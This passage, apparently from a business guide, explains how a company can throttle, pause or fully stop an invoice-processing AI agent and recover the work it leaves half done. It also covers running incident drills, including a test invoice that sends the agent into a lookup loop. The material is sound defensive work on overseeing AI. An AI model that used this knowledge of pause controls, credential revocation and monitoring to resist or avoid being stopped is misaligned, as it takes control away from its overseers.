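A company can respond to a suspected problem without shutting the agent down completely. Dehghantanha and Homayoun suggest that monitoring software reduce the agent's autonomy, for example by blocking its tools, letting it only simulate actions, or requiring a person to approve each step. The invoice agent could keep reading invoices and suggesting matches while the payment system rejects its drafts.

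For a complete stop, they recommend revoking the agent's credentials, cutting its network connections and freezing its queues, while preserving its memory and logs for investigators. The manufacturer should let people other than the CISO stop the agent. Any of the six clerks should be able to pause it, because a clerk is likely to notice the first strange draft, and the security analyst on duty should be able to revoke its credentials. Restarting the agent should require both the finance director and the CISO to agree. A mistaken pause delays work by a few hours, which is less harmful than a clerk hesitating because she isn't sure she is allowed to press the button.

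A stop leaves work at several stages, and each needs a different treatment.

| Work at the moment of the stop | What to do with it |
|---|---|
| Unread emails | Clerks take them over, starting with the invoices due soonest |
| Runs that the agent had half finished | Someone compares the log with the records and completes or reverses each one |
| Drafts that await release | The payment system holds every draft since the last time the agent was known to work properly |
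| Released payments that the bank hasn't yet processed | The finance manager asks the bank to hold any doubtful ones |

Restarting the agent can also make it draft the same payment twice if it had not yet marked the invoice as done. The payment system should therefore reject a second draft for the same supplier and invoice number.

The clerks also need enough time and practice to take over. At full scale the agent handles 200 invoices a day, which would take clerks almost 17 hours at five minutes each. If the company has moved half of its clerks to other jobs by then, the finance director may feel unable to leave the agent switched off, even if the approval provides for stopping it.

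### Rehearsing an incident

Companies may be better at stopping agents than at working out what the agents did. IT Brew cites a survey by the vendor WanAware in which about 90% of IT leaders believed they could find and remove a rogue agent, but only 26% expected to know within minutes how much harm it had done. These figures reflect beliefs, but a company can measure its own ability to do both.

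Dehghantanha and Homayoun recommend regular fire drills. A tester causes a harmless incident that monitoring should detect, for example by sending a prompt that puts the agent into an endless loop, and times how long the company takes to contain it. At the manufacturer, the tester could invent a supplier and send an invoice that makes the agent look up orders over and over. Only a few people should know about the drill beforehand.

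Suppose the alert goes off after 6 minutes and the analyst on duty revokes the agent's credentials after 19. The agent makes its last tool call a minute later, when its token expires. The drill has gone well so far, but the staff then need three hours to list the records the agent touched, because the supplier database and the payment system use different reference numbers. Until they finish, nobody knows which payments are safe to release. In a real incident, matching the reference numbers across the two systems would help more than getting the alert a few minutes sooner.

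Parthasarathi advises companies to assume that an incident will happen and that nobody will clearly be at fault. A good drill therefore includes awkward decisions as well as technical ones. The company could hold one at night while the finance director is on leave, to find out whether her deputy knows that he may keep the agent switched off and whether anyone has told the clerks which suppliers to pay first. Afterwards, the tester adds the invoice that set off the loop to the regression test, so that every later version of the agent is tested on it.
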